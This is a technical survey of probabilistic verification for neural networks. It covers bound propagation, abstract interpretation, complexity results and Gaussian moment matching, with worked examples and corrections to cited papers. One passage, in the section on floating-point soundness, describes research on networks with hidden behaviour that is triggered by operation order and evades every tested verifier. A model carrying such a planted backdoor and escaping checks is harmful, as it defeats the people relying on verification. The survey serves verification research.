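# Propagating probability distributions and probabilistic bounds through neural networks

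## What it means to bound the probability of a violation

Probabilistic verification of neural networks is a branch of formal verification, which proves mathematically what a program can and cannot do. It deals with networks whose inputs are random, such as a noisy radar reading or a loan applicant drawn from some population. Given a probability distribution for the input, it aims to find the probability that the output violates a requirement and, if possible, to prove the answer.

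Most work on verifying networks addresses the stricter question of whether any input in a given set leads to a violation. A yes leaves open how many inputs do. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance that has become a standard test case. One safety requirement fails for 34 of the 45. For one of those 34, a leading worst-case verifier found a violating input in about eight seconds and stopped. Marzari and colleagues then ran a randomised count of the violating inputs, which took four hours and put them between 2.35% and 5.22% of the input range, with 99% confidence. Whether that is a lot depends on how often such inputs occur in flight, so judging it requires a probability distribution over the inputs.

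### Networks, properties and distributions

Here, a network is a function f that maps n real numbers to m real numbers, layer by layer. Each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds constants (an affine map), then applies an activation function to each result, called a preactivation. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network with only ReLUs is piecewise linear, because it is affine once we fix which ReLUs are on and which are off. A linear region is a set of inputs on which every ReLU stays on or stays off.

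A property is a condition that the output should meet, usually a set of linear inequalities. The input X is a random vector with a stated distribution. Running X through the network gives a random output f(X), whose distribution goes by the name of output distribution or pushforward: the probability of any set of outputs is the probability of the inputs that f sends there. The violation probability is then

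p = P(f(X) breaks the property).

The probability of a violation can be found by computing the density of the output and integrating it over the bad outputs. This works for a network with two neurons, but Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, call computing the output distribution prohibitive except in special cases. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) reject the method for the same reason in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*.

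### A network small enough to solve exactly

Let x₁ and x₂ be independent standard normal variables, and let

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

In the two-neuron example, the property is y ≤ 3, so an output above 3 is a violation. The example is useful because we can compare any method's answer with the correct one.

The two ReLUs switch between off and on at the lines x₂ = −x₁ and x₂ = x₁, which divide the plane into four wedges of probability ¼ each. In the left wedge, both ReLUs are off and y = 0, so no violation occurs. In the right wedge, where x₁ > |x₂|, both are on and the x₂ terms cancel, giving y = 2x₁. In the upper wedge, only the first is on and y = x₁ + x₂. In the lower wedge, only the second is on and y = x₁ − x₂.

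A violation in the right wedge requires x₁ > 1.5 and |x₂| < x₁. For a given x₁, the condition on x₂ has probability 2Φ(x₁) − 1, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The wedge therefore contributes the integral of φ(x)(2Φ(x) − 1) from 1.5 to infinity, where φ is the standard normal density. The integrand is the derivative of Φ(x)² − Φ(x), so the integral is Φ(1.5)(1 − Φ(1.5)) ≈ 0.06234.

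For the upper wedge, note that x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are uncorrelated and jointly normal, hence independent, each with variance 2. A violation there needs the first to exceed 3 and the second to be negative, which has probability ½(1 − Φ(3/√2)). The lower wedge contributes the same again, and the two together make 1 − Φ(3/√2) = 0.01695. So

p = 0.06234 + 0.01695 = 0.0793.

Nothing in the argument depends on the number 3. For any threshold t ≥ 0,

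P(y > t) = Φ(t/2)(1 − Φ(t/2)) + 1 − Φ(t/√2),

which is the whole output distribution, including the lump of probability ¼ at y = 0.

The sum above is easy to compute for four regions. An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, which allows up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns. Only a tiny fraction of these correspond to any input, but that still leaves too many to sum by hand, and most methods in this field try to avoid listing them all.

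### What a worst-case proof is worth

The main tool that probabilistic methods borrow from worst-case verification is bound propagation, which computes guaranteed output bounds for a whole set of inputs by passing bounds from layer to layer. It is a case of abstract interpretation, an older technique for analysing programs that replaces each operation with a version that acts on sets. The set this version returns must contain every output the original operation can produce from the input set, though it may contain other values too. If this holds for each operation, it holds for the whole network, which is a composition of them.

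Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, starts with interval arithmetic, which represents each set as a range for each number. For an affine map with coefficients cᵢ and inputs between lᵢ and uᵢ, the lower bound is the sum of the smaller of cᵢlᵢ and cᵢuᵢ, and the upper bound is the sum of the larger. A ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both ends of its input range gives the output range. The method's weakness is that it does not track how the numbers depend on each other. In Albarghouthi's example, a network computes x + (−x), which is always 0, but interval arithmetic returns [−1, 1] for x in [0, 1].

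The two-neuron example has the same problem. When both inputs lie between −r and r, both preactivations range over [−2r, 2r], so both neurons are unstable, meaning that their preactivations may have either sign. Each ReLU then has the range [0, 2r], and adding these ranges gives [0, 4r]. The output actually never exceeds 2r. The two neurons cannot both reach 2r at once, because the first does so only when x₂ = r and the second only when x₂ = −r.

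A linear relaxation recovers part of the loss. Over a range [l, u] that contains zero, the ReLU lies below the straight line u(z − l)/(u − l), and above both 0 and z. With l = −2r and u = 2r the upper line is z/2 + r. Adding the lines for the two neurons gives y ≤ x₁ + 2r, since the x₂ terms cancel, and therefore y ≤ 3r on the square. (Bounds of this kind stay linear in the inputs for as long as possible, which is why the cancellation survives.)

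To get from such a bound to a probability takes one step. Suppose somebody has proved that the network is safe on a set E, and that X falls in E with probability 1 − δ. Violations can then occur only outside E, so p ≤ δ. Fazlyab and colleagues state this as a lemma and build their method on it. Here is the result for the largest square on which each kind of bound keeps y at or below 3:

| Bound on y over the square | Largest half-width | Probability of the square | Cap on p |
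|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic, 4r | 0.75 | 0.299 | 0.701 |
| Linear relaxation, 3r | 1 | 0.466 | 0.534 |
| True maximum, 2r | 1.5 | 0.751 | 0.249 |

All three caps are correct, but even the best is about three times the true probability, 0.0793. A tighter bound on y cannot help, because the last row already uses the exact maximum. The remaining gap comes from the shape of the set. The square leaves out inputs with very negative x₁, so the cap includes their probability even though most of them are harmless. Removing the square's left side gives the set x₁ ≤ 1.5 and |x₂| ≤ 1.5, where y still never exceeds 3, and lowers the cap to 0.191.

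Fazlyab and colleagues use ellipsoids instead of boxes because ellipsoids match the contours of a Gaussian and suit the optimisation they run. In the two-neuron example the ellipsoid is a disc. The largest safe disc has radius 1.5 and contains the input with probability 0.675, which caps the probability of a violation at 0.325. When only the mean and covariance of the input are known, their method uses a version of Chebyshev's inequality, and the same disc gives a cap of 2/1.5² = 0.889. Both caps rest on the same proof about the network, and the second is higher only because less is assumed about the input.

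### Rare violations and deliberate ones

A worst-case proof does not use the input distribution. The inequality y ≤ 3 holds everywhere on the square of half-width 1.5, whether the inputs are correlated, uniform, or chosen one at a time by an adversary. Any distribution confined to that square therefore has violation probability zero.

A low violation probability does not imply that no input causes a violation. If the threshold in the two-neuron example is raised from 3 to 10, the formula gives a violation probability of about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. Yet someone who can choose the input can easily find a violation, such as (5.1, 0), which gives y = 10.2, because increasing x₁ always increases y once either ReLU is on. A low violation probability therefore describes only random disturbances of the stated kind, and it is the wrong property to require of a network exposed to an attacker. It may well be the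 right one for sensor noise, because Gaussian noise has no largest value and the two-neuron network would therefore fail a requirement of safety on every possible input at any threshold.

### Bounds, confidence statements and estimates

Papers on this subject report numbers that look alike and carry very different guarantees.

Sound probability bounds are a lower and an upper number that certainly enclose p, given the stated distribution. The upper one comes from regions proved safe, as above. The lower one comes from regions proved unsafe. In the two-neuron example, the fact that ReLU(z) ≥ z gives y ≥ 2x₁ everywhere, so every input with x₁ > 1.5 is a violation, and p is at least 1 − Φ(1.5) = 0.0668. Together with the safe strip from before, this yields

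0.0668 ≤ p ≤ 0.191.

The gap of 0.125 is the undecided mass, the probability of the regions not yet proved safe or unsafe. In this example, these regions are the inputs with x₁ ≤ 1.5 and |x₂| > 1.5. Splitting them into smaller boxes and trying to prove each box safe or unsafe would narrow the gap, and several methods are ways of doing this efficiently.

A confidence statement is a bound obtained from random samples, which may be wrong with a small, stated probability. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, call algorithms that produce such bounds "probably sound". The count for ACAS Xu was an example, and Marzari and colleagues also ran their randomised algorithm on a few networks small enough for an exact count. On one with two input variables, the exact count took 234 minutes and found that 20.78% of the inputs violated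 the property. The randomised algorithm took 42 minutes and returned the interval from 19.7% to 22.6%. Each end of the interval had less than a 1% chance of being wrong. That chance comes from the algorithm's random choices, not from the randomness of the network's input. The two are easy to confuse because both are given as percentages.

An estimate comes with no guarantee about its error. Examples are the fraction of violations in a sample, quoted without an interval, and the tail probability of a bell curve fitted to the output. Estimates are often much closer to the truth than any bound that one could prove in the same time, but one cannot tell from the number alone when this is so. The word "estimate" is not always used in this sense. Li and colleagues write of conservatively estimating the probability, but their algorithm returns a pair of bounds.

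### What a sound bound rests on

Boetius and colleagues prove that their algorithm's bounds enclose the true probability at every stage of the computation, provided that the bounds on each region are valid. Regions that the algorithm has marked as satisfying the property do satisfy it, so their total probability cannot exceed the probability of satisfaction. Likewise, the total probability of the regions marked as violating the property cannot exceed the probability of violation. The guarantee also depends on some conditions outside the theorem.

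Bounds on the violation probability are guaranteed to hold only if the assumed input distribution is correct. In the two-neuron example, increasing the inputs' standard deviation from 1 to 1.2 raises the violation probability from 0.079 to 0.133. Sound bounds computed for a standard deviation of 1 could exclude 0.133 even though the method made no error. Some methods weaken the assumption by working with a whole family of distributions at once.

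The region bounds must be valid, which in practice means trusting an implementation of interval arithmetic or a linear relaxation. Loose bounds do not affect soundness, but wrongly marking even one region as safe can invalidate the upper bound on the violation probability.

Next comes integration. Whoever adds up the probabilities of regions must know those probabilities exactly, or at least bound them, and this is the main reason why so many methods use boxes. If the coordinates are independent, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its sides, and for a normal variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ

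P(a ≤ x ≤ b) = ½ [erf((b − μ)/(σ√2)) − erf((a − μ)/(σ√2))],

where erf is the error function, which any numerical library supplies. Correlated Gaussian inputs need a small trick. Boetius and colleagues write such an input as Ax + μ with x standard normal, and treat this affine map as an extra first layer of the network. Li and colleagues align the boxes with the axes of the Gaussian, which comes to much the same thing. Polytopes of general shape have no comparable formula.

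Truncation replaces an unbounded distribution with one on a bounded set, which can leave a small amount of probability unaccounted for. Li and colleagues begin with a bounded set that holds, for example, more than 99.999% of the input probability. Their bounds remain valid because they compute the upper bound on safety as 1 minus the probability of the unsafe regions, which allows the discarded part to be either safe or unsafe. However, their claim about the final gap between the bounds needs a slight correction. The algorithm stops when the undecided regions inside the bounded set have total probability below a tolerance ε, so the true gap can exceed ε by as much as the probability outside the set.

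The discarded probability matters when the violation itself is rare. In the two-neuron example with threshold 10, a square that holds 99.999% of the probability has half-width about 4.56, and y never exceeds 9.13 on it. Ignoring the probability outside the square would therefore give a violation probability of zero. Counting the discarded 0.00001 gives a correct upper bound of 0.00001, but this is about 35 times the true value, and only a larger square can tighten it.

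Last, computers round the results of arithmetic. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs that contradicted the robustness claims of a verifier that ignored rounding. Many later verifiers round their bounds outwards, which keeps the bounds sound for an ideal network that computes with real numbers. A deployed network uses floating-point addition, whose result depends on the order of the terms. For example, in double precision with rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that bounds that are sound for the ideal network need not hold for the deployed one. They also built networks with hidden behaviour that switches on only under a particular order or precision of operations, and every verifier they tested failed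 to bound the outputs of those networks.

It is harder to say how much rounding affects a violation probability. In a network that nobody has tampered with, it should change the verdict only for inputs whose output lies extremely close to the threshold, and those inputs will usually have little probability. A planted backdoor, however, can alter the output everywhere. Probabilistic methods also introduce rounding errors when they sum the box probabilities, of which there may be millions. Boetius and colleagues say they do not deal with these errors, though they expect that their approach could be extended to do so. Until then, "sound" in this literature generally means sound in exact arithmetic.

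### How hard the problem is

Deciding whether a ReLU network has any violating input is NP-complete. Computing the violation probability is a counting problem, and Marzari and colleagues show that counting violating inputs is #P-complete. The class #P (read "sharp P") consists of counting problems in which a computer can check each candidate solution quickly. The #P-complete problems are the hardest in this class, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them.

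The proof turns a logical formula into a network. The formula is a conjunction of clauses, each of which joins three literals (variables or negated variables) by "or", and counting the true-false assignments that satisfy such a formula is a classic #P-complete problem. Represent true by 1 and false by 0. The affine map 1 − x then negates a variable, and for literals q₁, q₂ and q₃ the expression

1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃)

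equals 1 if at least one of them is true and 0 otherwise. Add up these values over all k clauses, and the output equals k exactly when the assignment satisfies the whole formula. Define that output as the violation. Each satisfying assignment is now one violating input and the other way round, so whoever can count the violations can count the assignments.

The argument depends on restricting the inputs to 0 and 1. If they could take any value in between, setting every variable to ½ would bring each clause to 1 and appear to satisfy every formula, including those with no solution. Marzari and colleagues therefore assume discrete inputs, on the ground that a machine represents only finitely many numbers anyway. Under the uniform distribution on the 2ⁿ inputs, the violation probability is the count divided by 2ⁿ, so probabilistic verification in general is #P-hard, as Boetius and colleagues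 conclude. Computing sound bounds remains this hard if they must be very tight, since an interval narrower than 2⁻ⁿ leaves room for only one possible count.

The theorem concerns exact answers in the worst case, so useful bounds on particular networks may still be possible. Boetius and colleagues remark that it does not determine which problems can be solved in practice. Still, exact counting was slow when Marzari and colleagues tried it on networks with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. Their counter took between three and four hours with two inputs and had not finished after 24 hours with five.

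## Probabilistic abstract interpretation: from programs to a network on a grid

A neural network is a simple kind of program, and the problem of random inputs arose first for programs. Monniaux (2000), in *Abstract interpretation of probabilistic semantics*, gives the example of a photocopier whose control program reads redundant sensors so that it can tolerate a few failures. If too many sensors fail together, the program may have incorrect information about the machine's state. A worst-case analysis can only show that this is possible. The manufacturer would rather have an upper bound on its probability, and industrial safety regulations often require one, as Monniaux notes in *Backwards Abstract Interpretation of Probabilistic Programs*.

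Two ways of adding probabilities to abstract interpretation date from 2000. Monniaux's method gives guaranteed upper bounds. The other, by Alessandra Di Pierro and Herbert Wiklicky, gives the closest approximation in the least-squares sense, which may be too high or too low. Wiklicky and a co-author later applied this second method to neural networks.

### Sets with capped weights

Monniaux describes a probability distribution by a finite list of sets Z₁, Z₂, … with a cap cᵢ on each. The list stands for every distribution that one can split into parts μ₁, μ₂, …, where μᵢ lies wholly inside Zᵢ and has total weight at most cᵢ. The sets may overlap, because a program can send different inputs to the same output, and sets that start out separate may then end up overlapping. (If the weights are exact and add up to 1, such a list is a Dempster–Shafer structure, a standard way to describe imperfectly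 known probabilities.)

To run a program step f on the list, replace each Zᵢ by a set that contains f(Zᵢ) and leave the caps alone. Any worst-case method can supply the new sets, interval arithmetic for example. Monniaux proves that if the list covers the true distribution before the step, the new list covers it afterwards. The bound on an event is then

P(event) ≤ the sum of cᵢ over all i for which Zᵢ meets the event,

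since weight in the other sets cannot contribute. When a program draws independent random numbers, every combination of their sets becomes a new set and the caps multiply. So do the lengths of the lists, which Monniaux names as a practical danger.

The method gives only upper bounds, partly because a program may not halt, and then some of the probability never reaches the output. A network always produces an output, so we can compute an upper bound on the probability that the property holds and subtract it from 1 to get a lower bound on the violation probability. Other program analyses return both bounds directly, and *Probabilistic Output Analyses for Deterministic Programs* cites two of them.

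Monniaux tested the method on a program that adds four independent random numbers, each uniform between −1 and 1. He cut the range of each number into 10 pieces of length 0.2 and probability 0.1. A sum of four such pieces is an interval of length 0.8, which limits the resolution of the analysis. The sum falls between 0 and 0.2 with probability 0.066, but the caps on the intervals that overlap this range add up to a bound of 0.262. For the wider range from 0 to 1, the bound is 0.465 and the true probability is 0.300. Cutting each number's range into 100 pieces lowers the bound for the narrow range to 0.086. According to Monniaux, the abstraction records the masses quite exactly but loses information about where they lie. A small set of bad outputs therefore gets a poor bound unless the initial pieces are much smaller than that set.

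### Drawing all the random numbers first

Cousot and Monerau (2012), in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation*, set out a more general theory that includes ordinary abstract interpretation as a special case. They treat all of a program's random choices as if they were made before it starts. The outcome of these choices is a scenario ω, drawn from a space Ω with known probabilities, and once ω is fixed, the program runs deterministically. The meaning of a probabilistic program is then a function from Ω to ordinary program behaviours. For a network with random input, ω is the input and the function is the network.

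This separation allows several simplifications. One can run an existing worst-case analysis within each scenario. One can also merge scenarios by adding their probabilities, and the merged scenario's set of possible results must then contain all of theirs. Merging the inputs in each box of a grid into one scenario gives something close to Monniaux's list of weighted sets. Merging all of Ω into a single scenario removes the probabilities and leaves ordinary worst-case analysis. Finally, one can discard which scenario led to which result and keep only the distribution of the results.

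The theory allows conclusions such as "x lies between 1 and 4 with probability at least 0.7" when it is false, or too hard to prove, that x always lies in that range. These probabilities are lower bounds and may be loose, so they need not add up as exact probabilities do. Cousot and Monerau point out that an analysis may prove a higher bound for the range from 0 to 10 than the sum of its bounds for the two halves. For example, if the analysis has shown only that x lies between 4 and 6, the lower bound is 1 for the whole range and 0 for each half. The paper contains small worked examples but no implementation.

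### The closest approximation

Di Pierro and Wiklicky (2016), in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation*, restate the approach they introduced in 2000. A distribution over finitely many states is a vector, and a program step is a matrix T that turns one such vector into another. An abstraction is a matrix A that maps the long vector to a shorter one, for instance by adding up the probabilities of neighbouring states. Since A discards information, it has no inverse, and Di Pierro and Wiklicky use the Moore–Penrose pseudo-inverse in its place. This is the unique matrix G for which AG and GA are orthogonal projections onto the ranges of A and G. It follows that AGA = A, so that abstracting, going back and abstracting again gives the same result as abstracting once. The abstract version of the step is

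T# = A T G,

which goes back from the short vector to the long one, applies the real step, and abstracts the result. (Di Pierro and Wiklicky write vectors as rows, which reverses the order.)

For example, take a density on four grid cells with probabilities (0.5, 0.1, 0.1, 0.3). Let A add the first two and the last two, which gives (0.6, 0.4). The pseudo-inverse G splits each sum evenly between its two cells and returns (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2). Of all vectors that are constant on each pair, this one has the smallest squared distance from the original. Monniaux's method would keep the same two sums, but as upper bounds on the probabilities of the two pairs.

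| Event | True probability | Pseudo-inverse | Capped sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | at most 0.6 |
| Cell 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | at most 0.6 |
| Cells 1 and 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | at most 0.6 |
| Cells 2 and 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | at most 1 |

The pseudo-inverse is too low for cell 1 and too high for cell 2, and we cannot tell the direction of the error from the two numbers left after averaging. The caps are always valid, but those for cells 2 and 3 are useless. Neither method loses precision if the event is a union of whole pairs.

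Cousot and Monerau remark that this line of work gives up the usual notion of soundness. Di Pierro and Wiklicky agree that their framework is not an instance of the classical theory, and say that such an analysis is not guaranteed to "err on the safe side". They argue that a safe answer can be quite unrealistic, because it describes the worst case when one wanted the average. Least squares also lets them fit an abstraction to observed runs of a program by linear regression, which a theory of guaranteed bounds does not offer. Their defence is fair for performance analysis or testing, but weaker for a safety requirement, since the result is only an estimate, however well it minimises the squared error.

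### A network layer as a matrix

*Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2026) applies the pseudo-inverse to networks. The work was first presented at a workshop in 2024. The abstract version of a layer is f# = A′ f G, where f now stands for the layer's action on distributions, and A′ does for the layer's outputs what A does for its inputs.

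Their smallest example has two inputs, each uniform on the integers from −3 to 3, and a hidden layer whose two neurons both compute ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The abstraction keeps only whether each input is negative, zero or positive, which leaves nine combinations. On the original states, the affine part of the layer is a matrix with one column for each of the 49 input pairs and one row for each of the 13 possible sums. G spreads the probability of each sign combination evenly over the pairs that belong to it. Both neurons are then 0 with probability 4/7 and positive with probability 3/7, which is correct because 28 of the 49 pairs have a sum of zero or less.

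The answer is exact only because the input is uniform within each sign combination. If the input were always (1, −3), the method would keep only the sign combination "positive, negative" and spread the probability evenly over all pairs with those signs. A third of these pairs have a positive sum, so the method would give both neurons a probability of ⅓ of being positive, although the sum would always be −2.

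For real-valued inputs, Zhang and Wiklicky replace the signs with a grid. Their illustration groups 490,000 closely spaced points in the plane into 49 unit squares, each represented by its centre. They claim that this reduces the number of evaluations of the layer from 490,000 to 49. That saving requires evaluating the layer only at the centres, whereas the formula A′ f G would still spread each square's probability over its 10,000 points.

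We can try this on the two-neuron example, where the true violation probability is 0.0793. We centre the 49 cells on the integer points from −3 to 3 and stretch the outermost cells to cover the rest of the plane. The output exceeds 3 at every centre with x₁ ≥ 2 and also at (1, 3) and (1, −3). These cells have a total probability of 0.070, a slight underestimate. If we lower the threshold from 3 to 2.99, the true probability rises only from 0.079 to 0.080, but the estimate jumps to 0.104, an overestimate, because several centres have an output of exactly 3 and now count as violations. Capped sets with interval arithmetic on the same 49 cells, at the original threshold, give a wide but guaranteed range for the violation probability, from 0.007 to 0.317.

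Deep networks add a further source of error. Zhang and Wiklicky state that the abstract version of a composition is the composition of the abstract versions, which would let them treat each layer separately without adding error. With pseudo-inverses this is not true in general. For example, swapping cells 2 and 3 of the earlier four cells twice changes nothing, so the abstract version of the double swap should leave (1, 0) as it is. But the abstract version of a single swap spreads (1, 0) to (½, ½, 0, 0), swaps to get (½, 0, ½, 0), and adds the cells in each pair to get (½, ½). A second application leaves it at (½, ½). The claim holds only if the averaging between layers loses nothing, and Zhang and Wiklicky give no bound on the error otherwise.

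### Handwritten digits and the number of cells

Their one experiment with a trained network uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. The network is convolutional and has 887,530 parameters. Each image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with 256 possible values each, far too many combinations to list. Zhang and Wiklicky therefore divide the image into 16 blocks of 7 × 7 pixels and let each block be entirely dark or entirely bright, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 cells. They compute the input distribution by assigning each training image to a cell and counting the images in each cell.

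They report that the network is more likely to classify an image as a 3 when the top left corner is bright, and as a 2 or a 9 when the bottom right corner is. They do not compute the probability of violating any property or compare the abstract distribution with the network's behaviour on real images. The result is probably a poor guide to real digits, because a four-by-four pattern of solid blocks looks nothing like handwriting, and the network may well treat it differently from the images that share its cell. The collection also has only about 40,000 images, so at least 25,000 of the cells are empty.

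The blocks are so coarse because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If each of n inputs is divided into k ranges, there are kⁿ cells, and halving the cell width multiplies that number by 2ⁿ. With two brightness levels per pixel instead of per block, MNIST would need 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶. The same problem occurs in hidden layers. A layer with 50 neurons, as in ACAS Xu, has 2⁵⁰ (about 10¹⁵) cells even if each neuron is only on or off.

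Evaluating only the cell centres avoids the problem in the hidden layers, because 49 input cells can then lead to at most 49 hidden cells. But this makes the method a form of numerical integration that runs the network on one input per cell and weights each result by the cell's probability. The number of input cells is still exponential in the input dimension. Zhang and Wiklicky acknowledge that most of their examples are low-dimensional and leave high dimensions to future work.

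### Curves and clusters instead of cells

*Distribution and Clusters Approximations as Abstract Domains in Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation* (Zhang and Wiklicky, 2026) proposes alternatives to the grid. One of them, distribution approximation, fits a curve to the input probabilities and carries the curve through the layer. The worked example fits a sum of three bell shapes to 13 numbers, each with a probability. It tries all 286 ways of centring the bells on three of the data points and keeps the best fit. (The printed coefficients, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.3, are ten times too large, since the probabilities at the chosen centres are 0.08, 0.02 and 0.03.) The layer is f(x) = 2x + 1, and the new curve at x has the height of the old curve at f⁻¹(x).

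This rule is correct for probabilities attached to separate points but not for a density, because stretching the curve to twice its width without halving its height doubles the total probability. The rule also needs an inverse, which is a bigger problem because ReLU sends every negative number to 0 and so has no inverse. The paper's examples contain only affine layers.

Cluster approximation groups the input points into clusters and represents each cluster by its mean, which gets the cluster's total probability. The grid is a special case. An affine layer maps the mean of a cluster to the mean of its image, but ReLU generally does not. For example, a cluster split evenly between −1 and 1 has mean 0, which ReLU leaves unchanged, but the true mean after ReLU is ½.

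Zhang and Wiklicky also describe each cluster by a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. An affine layer Wx + b maps it exactly to a Gaussian with mean Wμ + b and covariance WΣWᵀ, but they apply the formula incorrectly. Their matrix has rows (2, −1) and (0, 1), and they leave both variances at 1/81 after the layer, whereas the formula gives variances of 5/81 and 1/81 and a covariance of −1/81. The cluster positions in these examples are also assumed, and the paper tests neither kind of approximation on a trained network.

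### Joining abstract interpretation with sampling

Zhang and Wiklicky cite an earlier proposal by Mangal, Nori and Orso, *Robustness of neural networks* (2019). Robustness usually means that no small change to an input alters the network's answer. Mangal et al. require this only with high probability under an input distribution, and propose to check it by combining abstract interpretation with sampling. Monniaux (2001) had already combined the two in program analysis, in an "abstract Monte-Carlo method".

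In the two-neuron example, the earlier worst-case proof showed that all violations lie in a region of probability 0.191, so we need to sample only there. About 41% of inputs drawn from this region will be violations, and multiplying the observed fraction by 0.191 gives an estimate of the violation probability. For the same accuracy, this takes about an eighth as many samples as drawing from the whole plane. A loose proof makes sampling less efficient but does not bias the estimate, because we still check whether each sampled input is a violation. However, the estimate can support only a confidence statement, not sound probability bounds.

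## Gaussian moment matching: carrying mean and covariance through layers

Moment matching avoids the exponential computation that a grid requires. It describes a layer by the mean and variance of every neuron and the covariance of every pair, which is 1,325 numbers for 50 neurons. It computes these numbers for each layer from those of the previous layer. The result is a Gaussian approximation to the output distribution. Its mean and variance are often very accurate, but a violation probability computed from it is only an estimate.

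### The rules for one layer

An affine map Wx + b turns a mean m into Wm + b and a covariance matrix S into WSWᵀ. This rule is exact for any inputs with finite variances, not only Gaussian ones.

For the ReLU, take a Gaussian preactivation z with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and write it as μ + σs with s standard normal. It is positive when s > −a, where a = μ/σ, so the mean of ReLU(z) is the integral of (μ + σs)φ(s) from −a to infinity. The integral of φ over that range is Φ(a), and the integral of sφ(s) is φ(a), because the derivative of φ(s) is −sφ(s). Therefore

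E[ReLU(z)] = μΦ(a) + σφ(a).

The second moment needs the integral of s²φ(s) as well, which is Φ(a) − aφ(a) after integration by parts. Expanding (μ + σs)² and collecting terms gives

E[ReLU(z)²] = (μ² + σ²)Φ(a) + μσφ(a),

and the variance is this minus the square of the mean. Wright, Nakahira and Moura (2024), in *An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks*, credit Brendan Frey and Geoffrey Hinton (1999) with the first formula for the ReLU mean in work on neural networks, and with an early version of the layer-by-layer algorithm.

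The covariance of two rectified Gaussians took longer. Wright and colleagues express it as a power series in the correlation ρ of the two preactivations. The first term of the series is

ρσ₁σ₂Φ(a₁)Φ(a₂),

which is the covariance before the ReLUs multiplied by the probability that each neuron is on. Later terms involve higher powers of ρ. In January 2026 two groups published closed formulas. The version in *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (Thompson and McCrory, 2026) gives the expected product of ReLU(z₁) and ReLU(z₂) as

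(μ₁μ₂ + ρσ₁σ₂)Φ₂(a₁, a₂) + μ₂σ₁φ(a₁)Φ(ω₂) + μ₁σ₂φ(a₂)Φ(ω₁) + σ₁σ₂(1 − ρ²)φ₂(a₁, a₂).

Here φ₂ and Φ₂ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of two standard normal variables with correlation ρ, ω₁ = (a₁ − ρa₂)/√(1 − ρ²), and ω₂ is the same with the indices swapped. Subtracting the product of the two means gives the covariance. To derive the result, Thompson and McCrory take the known formula for the expected product of two Gaussians given that both are positive, and multiply it by the probability that both are positive, Φ₂(a₁, a₂).

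The other group, Kuang and Lin (2026), treats residual layers in *Exact Gaussian Moment Matching for Residual Networks*. These layers add a linear copy of their input to the output of the activation function, so the calculation also requires the covariance between a rectified neuron and an unrectified one. For a ReLU, this covariance is Cov(z₁, z₂)Φ(a₁).

### From two moments to a probability

In the two-neuron example, the preactivations are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 2, so each ReLU output has mean √2φ(0) = 0.564 and variance 1 − 1/π = 0.682. Their sum y has mean 1.128 and variance 1.363. These moments are exact, but a Gaussian with the same moments exceeds 3 with probability 0.0545, while the true probability is 0.0793.

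The estimate is too low because y is skewed. It equals 0 a quarter of the time and has a long right tail, whereas the Gaussian is symmetric and puts probability 0.167 on negative outputs, which the network cannot produce. The relative error gets much worse at higher thresholds. Large outputs mostly come from the wedge where y = 2x₁, and 2x₁ has standard deviation 2, while the fitted Gaussian has standard deviation 1.17. With the threshold at 10, the Gaussian gives a probability of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, about 19 million times too small.

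Cantelli's inequality turns the same two moments into a guarantee. For any s ≥ 0, an output at least λ above its mean μ makes (y − μ + s)² at least (λ + s)². Markov's inequality then gives

P(y ≥ μ + λ) ≤ (σ² + s²)/(λ + s)²,

and the best choice, s = σ²/λ, yields σ²/(σ² + λ²). With λ = 3 − 1.128 this caps the violation probability at 0.280, which is sound but three and a half times the truth. No better bound can follow from the mean and variance alone. A variable that takes the value 3 with probability 0.280 and 0.400 otherwise has the same two moments and attains the bound. Improving on it takes more information, such as higher cumulants or constraints on the network that semidefinite programming can use.

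For the threshold 10, Cantelli's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.017, about 60,000 times the true probability. Both ways of using the moments are therefore inaccurate for rare violations, since Cantelli's bound is too high and the other method's estimate is too low.

### What happens at the second hidden layer

The moments above are exact because the network has one hidden layer and its preactivations are Gaussian. The preactivations of a second hidden layer are weighted sums of rectified Gaussians, so they are generally not Gaussian. Moment matching replaces their distribution with a Gaussian that has the same mean and covariance, applies the ReLU formulas again, and repeats this at every later layer.

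The usual justification for this step is the central limit theorem, since each preactivation in a wide layer is a sum of many terms. Wright and colleagues call this justification loose and list a theory of when the Gaussian approximation applies as an open problem. The terms need not be independent, and a trained network may give most of the weight to a few of them.

Adding a third neuron to the example shows the effect. This neuron computes ReLU(y − 3), the amount by which the output exceeds its limit. Its true mean is 0.065 and its true variance is 0.093. Moment matching treats y as Gaussian and gives a mean of 0.027, less than half the true value, and a variance of 0.023, about a quarter of the true value.

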